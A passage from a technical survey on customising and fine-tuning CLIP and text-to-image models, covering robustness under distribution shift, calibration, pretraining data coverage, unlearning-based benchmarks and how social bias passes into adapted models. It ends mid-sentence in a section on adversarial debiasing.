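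### Customising transformer-based generators

DreamBooth's captions and LoRA carried over to the newer models with few changes. Xia used them on FLUX.1-dev, *Anchor to Expand* on Stable Diffusion 3, and *Steering Guidance for Personalized Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) on SANA. According to *FreeFuse*, LoRA is still the most widely used customisation method, despite many proposed improvements.

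For FLUX.1-dev, Xia trained rank-32 updates on 342 layers instead of only a few attention matrices. The model processes the words of the prompt and the patches of the image as one sequence, so words and patches can attend to each other. Custom Diffusion is harder to transfer to this design because it relied on the prompt entering the network through separate cross-attention layers.

Tuning every weight has become less practical as models have grown. *Stencil* (2025) notes that tuning the U-Net tends to give the strongest likeness but scales poorly to large models and, when there are few photos, can damage what the model learned in pretraining.

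Textual inversion is now used mainly alongside LoRA. A learned word vector works only with the text encoder it was trained for, so vectors made for CLIP don't work in a model that uses Qwen3 as its text encoder. Research on the method continues. *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) fixes the vector's length at the vocabulary average and learns only its direction. In the paper's visual comparisons on SDXL, with and without LoRA, its images matched the prompts better than those from ordinary textual inversion.

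Developers also still use ControlNet with transformers, but they have to attach the new input differently because a transformer has no U-Net encoder to copy. *Compressing Image Style Training into a Single Model Forward* (2026) combines a ControlNet with a style LoRA on FLUX.2. The user doesn't have to train the LoRA, because a separate network generates it in a single pass from one or more pictures in the style. The user can then save and reuse it like any other LoRA.

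Some methods, such as IP-Adapter and FLUX-Redux, don't need a separate file for each subject. These modules are trained once and then accept reference pictures directly. They need no tuning for a new subject, but they can follow the pictures too closely. In Peng and colleagues' study, human raters gave one version of IP-Adapter on SDXL the highest score for likeness (0.76, compared with 0.57 for DreamBooth with LoRA) and the lowest for following the prompt (0.54, compared with 0.82).

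## How accuracy depends on the tuning data and on what pretraining covered

Papers on tuning usually test a model on images from the same collection as the tuning images. In practice, images often come from a different camera, hospital or country, a difference called a distribution shift. Tuning can raise accuracy on images like the tuning images and lower it on shifted ones.

### Why full fine-tuning can distort good features

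*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing, which freezes the encoder and trains only a linear classifier on its embeddings. The experiments covered ten distribution shifts and used CLIP and MoCo-v2, an encoder trained on images without labels. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those used for tuning, with an average accuracy of 85% against 83% for linear probing, but less accurate on the shifted images, with 59% against 66%.

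For example, suppose each input has two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right answer is $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The pretrained encoder computes $x_1 + x_2$, the feature the task needs, and a final layer multiplies it by a number $v$ that starts at 0. In every training example, $x_2$ is 0.

Linear probing learns v = 2, which is right for all inputs. Full fine-tuning adjusts v and the encoder's weight on $x_1$ at the same time. With very small steps, it ends at v = 1.25 and a weight of 1.6. Their product is 2, so the model fits every training example. But the encoder's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, so the model computes $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$ and is wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't 0.

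The general argument is similar. If a linear encoder B feeds a final layer v, and the loss is the squared error on an example x with answer y, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = -2\,(y - v^{\top}Bx)\,v\,x^{\top}$$

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then $x^{\top}u = 0$, so training never changes the encoder's output Bu. Training therefore changes the encoder's features for inputs like the training examples but not for inputs unlike them, and the final layer adapts only to the changed features. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They proved the result only for two-layer linear networks, but they also measured it in real networks, where features changed more for images from the training distribution than for shifted images.

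Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. With good features and a large shift, the fully tuned model was less accurate on shifted images than the linear probe throughout training. Training the linear classifier first and then tuning everything did help. In the example above, v would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so there would be no error left to distort the encoder. On the ten real shifts, this two-step method was 1 point more accurate than full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points more accurate on shifted ones.

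However, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing under shift when the pretrained features were poor or the new images were very close to the old ones.

### Averaging the tuned and original weights

Freezing the encoder prevents feature distortion but doesn't guarantee robustness. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) compared a plain CLIP model, ViT-L/14, with a linear classifier that CLIP's developers had trained on ImageNet using the same model's frozen encoder.

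| Test images | Plain CLIP | Linear classifier tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 85.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new collection of similar photos) | 70.1 | 75.9 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) | 88.9 | 84.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 60.2 | 57.4 |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions) | 70.0 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photos that an older classifier got wrong) | 77.2 | 75.3 |
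| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.3 | 71.8 |

A developer who tested only on ImageNet would see a gain of 9.2 points and miss the losses on four of the other sets. Choosing hyperparameters by ImageNet accuracy doesn't help avoid these losses either. Wortsman and colleagues found that small changes in hyperparameters could substantially change accuracy under distribution shift, and that they couldn't identify the best settings from accuracy on the target data. Higher learning rates often improved accuracy on the target data and lowered it elsewhere.

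Their remedy, WiSE-FT, is to tune the model as usual and then average its weights $\theta_1$ with the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Interpolating between the two models' weights gives plain CLIP at α = 0 and the tuned model at α = 1. Averaging the weights of two networks usually gives a useless network, because a network's output isn't a linear function of its weights. It works here because the tuned model started from the original. Accuracy stays high all along the line between them, though why it does is still an open question.

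With fully tuned CLIP models, averaging raised accuracy on the five shifted sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six other shifts, including satellite images, wildlife photos and video frames, setting α = 0.5 raised accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fully tuned model and lowered accuracy on the original task by at most 0.3 points. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 for users who know nothing about the shift they will face, since it was close to the best value in most of their experiments.

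Weight averaging is especially easy with LoRA. If tuning adds an update Δ to the original weights, the average is $\theta_0 + \alpha\Delta$, so setting α to 0.5 means merging the LoRA at half strength. But Wortsman and colleagues tested averaging with full fine-tuning and linear classifiers, so half strength may not be the best choice for a LoRA.

### Confidence after prompt tuning

A tuned model can also become wrong about how likely it is to be right. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the n predictions into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

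$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group b. Plain CLIP does fairly well on this measure. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that CLIP's error on new classes, averaged over ten datasets, was 4.43 points before tuning and 12.63 points after CoOp. For a model that is right 65% of the time on new classes, an error of 12.63 points could mean an average confidence of about 78%.

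*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that prompt tuning makes CLIP underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on new ones. Tuning narrows the gap between the best and second-best scores for the tuned classes and widens it for new ones. CLIP multiplies its scores by a large scale factor, so even a slightly wider gap makes it much more confident.

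The usual quick fix, dividing all the scores by one constant, is therefore less useful. It lowers confidence everywhere, which would help on new classes but make the model even less confident on the trained ones. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning* instead adds two terms to the training loss, one to separate the trained classes more clearly and one to keep the embeddings distributed as they are in plain CLIP.

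Calibration also depends on the starting prompt. Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt for each unlabelled test image. *SoC* (2026) compared 18 starting prompts for this method on two datasets and found large differences in calibration error. The penalty it proposes reduced the error for nearly all the prompts, but the differences between prompts remained.

Changing more of the network doesn't necessarily worsen calibration. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) examined federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Prompt tuning harmed calibration in this setting, while methods that tuned the inside of the encoders produced better-calibrated models.

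Efficient tuning does not always reduce robustness. M-PFT, which adds a margin on the angles between embeddings, did better than plain CLIP under natural distribution shifts, and its calibration error averaged about 2 points.

### Is CLIP robust because it has seen the test images?

All of these methods try to keep the robustness that CLIP already has. For models trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on sketches fairly well. CLIP does far better on sketches than this relationship predicts, possibly because its training data, which came from the web, contained the test sketches or very similar images.

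In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) studied this question using LAION, the public collection of web images, because OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training data. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch test images, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. Similar training images clearly help. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 69% of the sketches that had duplicates in the training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

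They then trained new CLIP models on about 200 million images, including all of ImageNet's training images, with the close matches removed. For each test sketch, they deleted every training image that was more similar to it than the most similar ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the data, and accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. When they did the same for ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%.

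These losses are real but explain little of CLIP's advantage. A model trained only on ImageNet and equally accurate on ordinary photos would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The new CLIP model scored 30 points higher, even though its training data had no closer matches to the sketches than ImageNet does.

### Removing whole visual styles

The 2023 experiment removed sketches that resembled the test sketches from the training set, but left many others. For a test sketch of a dog, it might remove similar dog sketches but keep sketches of cats, cars and chairs. The model could still learn from these how photographed objects look when drawn.

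In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) filtered training images by style to remove what they call domain contamination, where the training data contains images in the test set's style, even if it contains no copies of the test images. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous cases. They trained classifiers on most of these labels, then used the classifiers to extract 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from 200 million LAION images. They also removed images in the wrong style from the test sets.

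The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on 57 million images each.

| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when the training data contained none. The filter for natural images also removed ambiguous images, such as collages and pictures of text. Adding only renditions restored the lost accuracy (middle row), so the missing ambiguous images didn't cause the drop.

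The two studies are compatible. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their classifiers on the 2023 training set after close matches to any of the test sets had been removed, and found that at least 6.4% of what was left, or more than 11 million images, were renditions. CLIP needs to have seen many images in a similar style to a test sketch, but not the sketch itself or a near-copy.

These models were much smaller than OpenAI's, and their largest training set had 57 million images, compared with OpenAI's 400 million. However, the relative loss of accuracy was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so it probably doesn't disappear at a larger scale. A model that had seen only natural images still recognised some renditions, and models trained on more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

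### Seeing some classes in a new style

Often, a user's base model has seen the style but not the class, or the class but not in that style. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on controlled mixtures of images and tested them all on the same sketches.

A model trained almost entirely on natural images scored 19.5%. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%, so training on varied styles helps even with a style the model has not seen. A model that had also seen sketches of the tested classes scored 44.3%, so the other styles closed less than half of the gap between the first model and this one.

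Surprisingly, adding sketches of other classes to the varied mixture lowered accuracy from 30.1% to 28.1%. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches only with the classes sketched in training. When they instead used sketches of classes that weren't possible answers in the test, accuracy rose to 36.9%, which supports this explanation.

The same thing could happen in tuning. If a laboratory tunes CLIP on thermal images of cars and lorries and then adds the class "bicycle" by name alone, the model may classify thermal images of bicycles as cars. Kempf and colleagues studied pretraining, so this is only a plausible extension of their findings, but it is consistent with CoOp's drop in accuracy on new classes.

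### Accuracy grows with the logarithm of frequency

Coverage also varies between classes. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five sets of pretraining data. They counted a concept as present if the caption contained its name and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. They compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators, including several versions of Stable Diffusion.

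For CLIP, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the frequency f:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds about the same number of percentage points, b. If going from 100 to 1,000 examples adds 8 points, the next 8 points require 10,000 examples in total, and the 8 after that require 100,000. For the image generators, image quality scores followed a similar trend.

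Close matches between training and test images don't explain this trend. Udandarao and colleagues took a training set of about 200 million images and removed the 50 million most similar to the test sets. Overall accuracy fell substantially, but the trend persisted. It also appeared in models trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

More than two-thirds of concepts appeared at almost negligible rates relative to the size of the pretraining datasets. Different datasets also tend to lack the same concepts, because they all come from the web. Switching to another CLIP model trained on web data may therefore do little to improve accuracy on a rare class.

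To test rare classes, Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of the 290 concepts least frequent across the pretraining datasets, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models, with each extra point on ImageNet corresponding to about 1.6 extra points on the rare classes. Rare concepts may also be harder for reasons unrelated to how often they appear in the training data. A tropical kingbird, for example, looks a lot like other kingbirds.

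Accuracy improves slowly with more pretraining data. SigLIP 2 trained on 25 times as many images as CLIP. If each concept's share of the data stayed the same, that increase would improve accuracy only about 1.4 times as much as a tenfold increase would.

### Few-shot methods after CLIP unlearns the classes

The standard few-shot tests use flowers, cars, dogs and other classes that were probably in CLIP's pretraining data, so the labelled examples may mostly help CLIP use what it learned in pretraining. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri tried to measure how much the methods depend on this overlap.

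They couldn't retrain CLIP without the classes, so they made it unlearn one dataset at a time. Their method estimates how much each weight $\theta_i$ matters for the classes to forget and for other classes to keep, using the average squared gradient of the loss on each ($F_i^{\text{forget}}$ and $F_i^{\text{keep}}$). If a weight matters much more for the forgotten classes, the method shrinks it:

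$$\theta_i \leftarrow \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{F_i^{\text{keep}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\,1\right)\theta_i \quad \text{if } F_i^{\text{forget}} > \kappa\,F_i^{\text{keep}}$$

The constants κ and λ set how selective and how strong the shrinking is. On five other datasets, used only as a check, average accuracy fell by at most about 3 points.

Kravets and colleagues then tuned the altered model with 13 published methods, using 1 to 16 labelled images per class from the forgotten dataset, and repeated this for seven datasets. Averaged over datasets and numbers of images, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 15.3% for CoOp, from 74.7% to 20.1% for PromptSRC, and from 74.9% to 19.2% for CLIP-LoRA. The paper reports an average fall of 55 points across the 13 methods, though its detailed results imply 58.

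The paper's own method, SEPRES, fell only from 75.4% to about 56%. It trains prompts in both encoders and learns a free vector for each class, which it adds to the class's text embedding. This lets the classifier move each class separately, even if the text encoder no longer gives that class a useful embedding.

### Did CLIP really forget?

An unlearned model might have lost its information about a class, or it might still hold that information in a form that ordinary prompts don't reach. Only the first case resembles the situation of a user whose class is truly new to the model.

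Average zero-shot accuracy fell from 62.3% before unlearning to 3.5% afterwards. The paper lists the second figure as a fraction, 0.035, in a table where the other results are percentages. If it were a percentage, it would be well below the 0.8% or so expected from random guessing, which would mean that the model still recognised the classes and was avoiding the right answers. The actual figure of 3.5% is above chance, so it isn't evidence of hidden knowledge.

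After tuning on 16 images per class, SEPRES reached 97.6% accuracy on the forgotten flowers, compared with 97.5% without unlearning, so the image encoder must still have contained features that separate the flowers. Some of these could be general features, such as colour and petal shape, that CLIP would have learned without labelled flowers, so the result doesn't prove that specific knowledge of flowers survived.

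Six other methods, including CoOp, PromptSRC and CLIP-LoRA, all scored between 17.3% and 18.2% on Caltech101 with 16 images per class, and between 16.2% and 17.7% on the action dataset UCF101. Such similar scores from quite different methods suggest a common limit in the altered model. Unlearning likely gave many class names almost the same text embedding, which would make it hard for methods that rely on those names to separate the classes. Kravets and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would also account for the success of SEPRES, which has a free vector for each class.

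They ran a small-scale comparison between models that had unlearned a group of classes and models that had never seen it. They trained CLIP models from scratch on ImageNet, leaving out either dogs, birds or vehicles, and compared each with a model that had seen all of ImageNet and then unlearned the same group. The table shows average accuracy on the classes that were left out or unlearned, with 16 images per class for all the tuned methods.

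| Method | Original CLIP | Original CLIP after unlearning | Small CLIP that never saw the classes | Small CLIP after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 62.3 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 69.0 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| MaPLe | 74.3 | 14.6 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| CoOp | 78.5 | 22.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| PromptSRC | 81.4 | 29.2 | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 82.5 | 30.4 | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| SEPRES | 82.3 | 76.9 | 24.0 | 41.8 |

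For the older methods, the last two columns are similar, and Kravets and colleagues conclude that unlearning classes is a fair substitute for never training on them. But SEPRES, the most effective method, scored 41.8% after unlearning and 24.0% when the model had never seen the classes. On birds, it scored 56.4% and 28.6%. Apparently it could recover something that models trained without those classes lacked.

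The small models also can't show how the original CLIP would handle a new class, because they were trained on only about a million images and were right only about half the time even on classes they had seen. CLIP's encoder, trained on 400 million images, has many more general features to build on. The 55-point fall shows that few-shot methods rely heavily on what CLIP already contains, but it probably overstates the loss for a new class with a distinct name. SEPRES's 76.9% is probably too high, because unlearning left some knowledge behind.

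### Tuning CLIP for a new disease

Kravets and colleagues mention that users may need to recognise classes CLIP has never seen, such as emerging diseases. Suppose a hospital has 16 labelled skin photos of a disease that doctors first described in 2026. The original CLIP, from 2021, can't have learned the link between the disease's name and its appearance, so published few-shot scores on flowers or cars are a poor guide to how well tuning will work for this disease.

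Tuning may still work when the zero-shot score is low, because the image encoder may separate the disease from similar ones even if the text encoder hasn't learned its name. This seems to have happened with the forgotten flowers. The hospital can test for it with little compute by training a linear classifier on the frozen image embeddings, since the classifier doesn't use the name. If the classifier also fails on new patients, the embeddings may lack the necessary detail, and a different base model would probably help more than another way of learning prompts. BiomedCLIP, for example, was trained on biomedical images, which are more likely to include this style of image, even if they don't include the disease.

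The tuning set should include photos of the other skin conditions the model has to tell apart, taken with the same cameras where possible. Otherwise the model may learn to recognise the camera instead of the disease, or label every photo in that camera's style as one of the few conditions it has seen in that style.

The hospital also needs labelled test photos that it doesn't use for tuning, ideally from a second hospital. A small test set gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If the model correctly identifies 40 of 50 test photos of the disease, its true accuracy on such photos could easily be from about 67% to 89%. The same photos can show whether the model's confidence is too high, which is likely if someone added the disease by name alone to a classifier tuned on other conditions.

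## How social bias passes from training data to adapted models

*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) found that a photo search built on CLIP can return mostly men for the query "a photo of a smart person". Such a bias can reach a user in two steps. The base model learns associations between words and kinds of people from its pretraining data, and a model adapted from it may then keep them. The evidence for the first step is fairly strong, at least for gender. The second step, known as bias transfer, is harder to measure, and the results depend on which parts of the model people tune and what data they use.

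### Two measures of bias

One common measure compares how well a text matches images of women and images of men. If $v_c$ is the text embedding of a word c, such as "nurse", and F and M are sets of images of women and men with embeddings $u_i$, then

$$d(c) = \frac{\text{mean}_{i\in F}(u_i\cdot v_c) - \text{mean}_{i\in M}(u_i\cdot v_c)}{\text{std}_{i\in F\cup M}(u_i\cdot v_c)}$$

The measure d is a standardised difference in cosine similarity. If "nurse" has an average similarity of 0.23 with the images of women and 0.21 with the images of men, and the standard deviation over all the images is 0.02, then d is 1.

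The other measure, MaxSkew@k, looks at search results. A model ranks a collection of face photos by how well they match a neutral description, and the top k photos are compared with the whole collection:

$$\text{MaxSkew@}k = \max_{a}\,\log\frac{f_a}{f'_a}$$

Here $f_a$ is group a's share of the top k, and $f'_a$ is its share of the whole collection. If men appear in half of the photos but in 63% of the top 1,000, the score is log(0.63/0.50), or about 0.23. Berg and colleagues report a gender score of 0.233 for CLIP's ViT-B/16 model, averaged over many descriptions.

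MaxSkew is 0 when every group has its expected share, and it doesn't show which group the model favours. Its maximum rises with the number of groups, from log 2 (0.69) for two equal groups to log 7 (1.95) for seven. The same CLIP model scored 0.549 for race on a dataset with seven racial groups. Berg and colleagues describe this as more than twice the gender bias, but the race score is slightly smaller than the gender score when each is divided by its maximum.

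They also found that the results of an association test closely related to d varied too much with the model architecture, the test images and even small changes in wording. Scores from either measure are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same images and texts.

### Who appears in LAION-400M

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied where the bias comes from by labelling the people in LAION's set of about 400 million captioned images. They used an object detector to draw boxes around people and discarded the smallest, which left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

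To label the boxes, the researchers first had three multimodal language models classify several million of them by perceived gender and race. They then trained two smaller classifiers, mainly on the boxes where all three models agreed, and used those classifiers to label the rest. The labels describe appearance, not identity, and the race labels are uncertain. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the race classifier's agreement with human annotators was 0.64. Two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.65, so the difficulty comes mostly from the categories rather than the classifier.

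About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are unclear or show both. About 28% show people who appear White, four times as many as the next largest group, and race is unclear in more than half.

Girrbach and colleagues selected the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Among these, men were over-represented by 57% compared with their share of the whole dataset. People perceived as Black were over-represented by 51% and people perceived as Middle Eastern by 206%, which is about three times their usual share. People perceived as White or East Asian were each under-represented by 22%.

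When a caption contains a crime word, the person pictured could be a suspect, a victim, a judge or a police officer. CLIP's training doesn't distinguish between these roles.

### How well captions predict a model's gender bias

Girrbach and colleagues next checked whether these associations in the data match those in models. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they found the images whose captions contained the word and, among those showing a single gender, calculated the share that showed women. They then calculated d for the same word in a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M and fitted a straight line to the shares and d values.

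The fitted line explained 71% of the variation in CLIP's gender bias when the test images came from LAION, and 57% and 64% with two other image collections. The pattern was similar across 12 CLIP models. For Stable Diffusion, the measure was how many of 100 usable images generated for each word showed women. The line explained 64% of the variation for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4.

This simple count explains 60 to 70% of the variation in bias between words, a close match for a measure that ignores everything else in the captions. The percentage shows how predictable the bias is from word to word, not how much of it the data caused, because a straight line can fit perfectly however steep it is. If a model doubled every word's distance from an even split between men and women, the line would explain 100% of the variation, even though the model had made the bias much worse. A separate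 comparison is needed to show whether training amplifies the bias.

The result is also a correlation. A stronger test would be to rebalance the images for some words, train a new CLIP model and check whether the bias changed for those words only. Girrbach and colleagues had no such model. Their results for race were also inconclusive, because too few captions came with images of people who weren't White.

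Stable Diffusion's U-Net learned from LAION, but its text encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP and is a second possible source of bias. *LightFair* (2025) measured bias in both components and found that the text encoder introduces bias, which the U-Net then amplifies. LAION's captions may still predict the bias in Stable Diffusion's output well, because OpenAI's training data also came from the web and probably contains similar stereotypes.

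### Which pretraining choices predict bias

If bias comes largely from the data, models trained on different data should differ in bias. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They used 26 association tests, which measure whether a model links one group more than another with pleasant words or pictures. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature of the models contributed to the scores.

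The choice of dataset was a significant predictor of bias scores, but architecture, number of parameters and number of training images were not. Models trained on datasets that developers had filtered to improve accuracy had some of the highest scores. The highest were for models trained on DFN, whose developers used a neural network to select the image-text pairs. These models scored 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, an older dataset that replaces people's names with a generic word.

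However, eight of the 26 tests don't involve people. They check whether a model associates pleasantness more with flowers than with insects, or more with musical instruments than with weapons. More accurate models scored higher on these tests, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, while scores on the tests about people showed no consistent relationship with accuracy. The regression pooled all the tests, so part of DFN's high score may come from its models recognizing flowers and weapons better.

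A larger comparison seems to reach the opposite conclusion about DFN. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models, partly on identifying whether celebrities in photos had blonde hair. They divided the photos into four groups by gender and hair colour and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group, usually blonde men. Models trained on the largest DFN dataset had the highest average worst-group accuracy, at 86.2%.

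The two studies measure different things. A model can recognise a man's blonde hair correctly and still associate men with unpleasant words. DFN may therefore work well for labelling hair colour but poorly for ranking portraits by how well they match the word "trustworthy".

Both studies suggest that using a larger network doesn't reliably reduce bias. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the image encoder changed, Sarridis and colleagues found that the larger model was 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 0.6 points less accurate on the worst-performing group of celebrity photos. The studies differ on dataset size. Models trained on larger datasets tended to have better worst-group accuracy among the 194 models, but dataset size didn't significantly predict association bias among the 131.

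### Ten CLIP models joined to one language model

When people use CLIP without tuning it, bias in its embeddings shows up in the results. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.83 between bias in the embeddings and bias in search results over 114 analyses. Much of this correlation is expected, because both measures come from the same cosine similarities. If a face has a high similarity with unpleasant words, a search for the words closest to that face will return unpleasant words.

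Tuning adds new parameters and new data, which could weaken the link between a pretrained model's bias and the adapted model's bias. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Global to Local* by building ten chatbots that accept images, each with a different CLIP model. They chose CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. Each chatbot used the same language model, Phi-3, and the same training data. Training changed only the connector, the small network between CLIP and the language model.

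Ramos and colleagues measured bias in each CLIP model before this training and in each chatbot afterwards, when it answered questions about images or wrote captions. They calculated 28 correlations between the two, covering different combinations of bias measure, task and personal attribute. The strongest, between ethnicity bias in CLIP and skin-tone bias in the chatbot, was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. Most were weak, and none was statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

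Their explanation is that the ten chatbots end up representing images in nearly the same way because every connector has to produce input that the same frozen language model can use. To check this, they calculated the similarity between every pair of test images in each model, then compared these lists between models. The average similarity between two models' lists rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after.

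The conclusion that CLIP's bias is "largely irrelevant" downstream is uncertain because it is based on only ten models. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be about 0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it about 70% of the time, and detecting it reliably would take about 30 models.

The ten CLIP models may also be too alike. They come from a set of 29 trained on differently sized parts of LAION, so their data source hardly varies, and data source was the best predictor of bias in the comparison of 131 models. Each model's bias score also depends on the test images. Ramos and colleagues found that the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures containing guitars. Noise in the scores before training makes any correlation with bias after training look weaker.

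The convergence result may be overstated. If a connector gives all images fairly similar outputs, all its similarity scores are close to 1, and two such lists of scores will match closely even if the models disagree about which images are most alike. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them would show how much of the increase reflects real agreement.

Even if the chatbots do converge, they could converge on a shared bias. All ten CLIP models might associate men with crime, and all ten chatbots might inherit this to about the same degree. The correlation would then be close to zero, because there would be no differences between the models to correlate. The experiment suggests that switching to a somewhat less biased CLIP model may not make a chatbot fairer, but it can't show whether the chatbot would be fairer if CLIP had no bias at all.

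### The amount and balance of the tuning data

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) tests this more directly by deliberately building a strongly biased base model. Wang and Russakovsky trained an image classifier to tell men from women, so that its features would depend heavily on gender. They also trained three control models on less gendered tasks, such as detecting hats. They then tuned all four models to recognise 11 attributes in celebrity photos, using 1,024 photos for each attribute, and measured how much more often each model wrongly reported an attribute for one gender than the other.

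Starting from the gendered model made no difference for seven attributes but led to more bias for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blonde hair and bags under the eyes). Bias was more likely to transfer when the attribute was hard to see or strongly correlated with gender in the tuning data, and when there were few tuning images. The base model's effect on bias disappeared after about 512 tuning images for earrings, but only after about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, which are harder to see.

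Changing the balance of the tuning data also reduced the bias. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the tuning photos, and the tuned model wrongly reported eye bags 46 percentage points more often in men than in women. Raising the women's share to 30% cut the gap to 27 points with no loss of accuracy. Raising it to 40% cut the gap to 5 points, and the accuracy score (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.85. Giving more weight to existing photos instead of collecting new ones also reduced the gap, but by less.

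Rebalancing the tuning data also worked for groups that the base model had rarely seen. Wang and Russakovsky took a model pretrained on ImageNet, whose photos come mostly from richer countries, and tuned it on only 128 images to recognise household objects from around the world. When the share of images from a geographically diverse collection rose from 10% to 20%, or about 13 more photos, accuracy on that collection rose from 8.4% to 21.7%. A more diverse base model, tuned with the share still at 10%, reached only 13.1%.

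These experiments tuned every weight of a ResNet-50, so they show roughly the most that tuning data can do to change inherited bias. People who tune CLIP often use 16 images per class and freeze the encoders, and both choices should make inherited bias more likely to persist. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that frozen layers explain why an earlier study found biases persisting even when the tuning data didn't contain them. The chatbots in Ramos and colleagues' experiment also had a frozen CLIP, but their connectors were trained on more than half a million examples, so the tuning data had far more influence than in few-shot adaptation.

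Someone tuning CLIP to recognise "manager" in staff photos should look at the 16 training examples first. If 13 of them show men, replacing five of those with photos of women takes little effort and may help more than switching to another base model.

LoRA falls between these cases because it changes the network's internal weights, but only within a narrow set of directions. *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on vision and language tasks. LoRA increased the differences between groups in some cases, but not consistently, and it was often as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. *FairLoRA* (2024) reached the same conclusion for vision models, including CLIP tested on images of objects from around the world.

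*Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that when language models were tuned to be less toxic, low-rank LoRA updates tended to leave more of the original toxicity in place. A low-rank update may be enough to teach a model a new task without being enough to remove an existing flaw. Nobody seems to have tested whether this also happens with social bias in CLIP.

### Removing bias from CLIP

Berg and colleagues reduce CLIP's bias with the technique behind CoOp. They add two trainable vectors to the text prompt and keep both encoders frozen. For each face photo, CLIP calculates its similarity with a set of descriptions such as "a photo of a good person" and "a photo of a criminal person". A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the person's gender from these similarities alone. If it succeeds, the similarities must differ between men and women.

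The adversary learns to reduce its own error, $L_{\text{adv}}$, while the prompt vectors learn to increase it. The loss for the prompt vectors is
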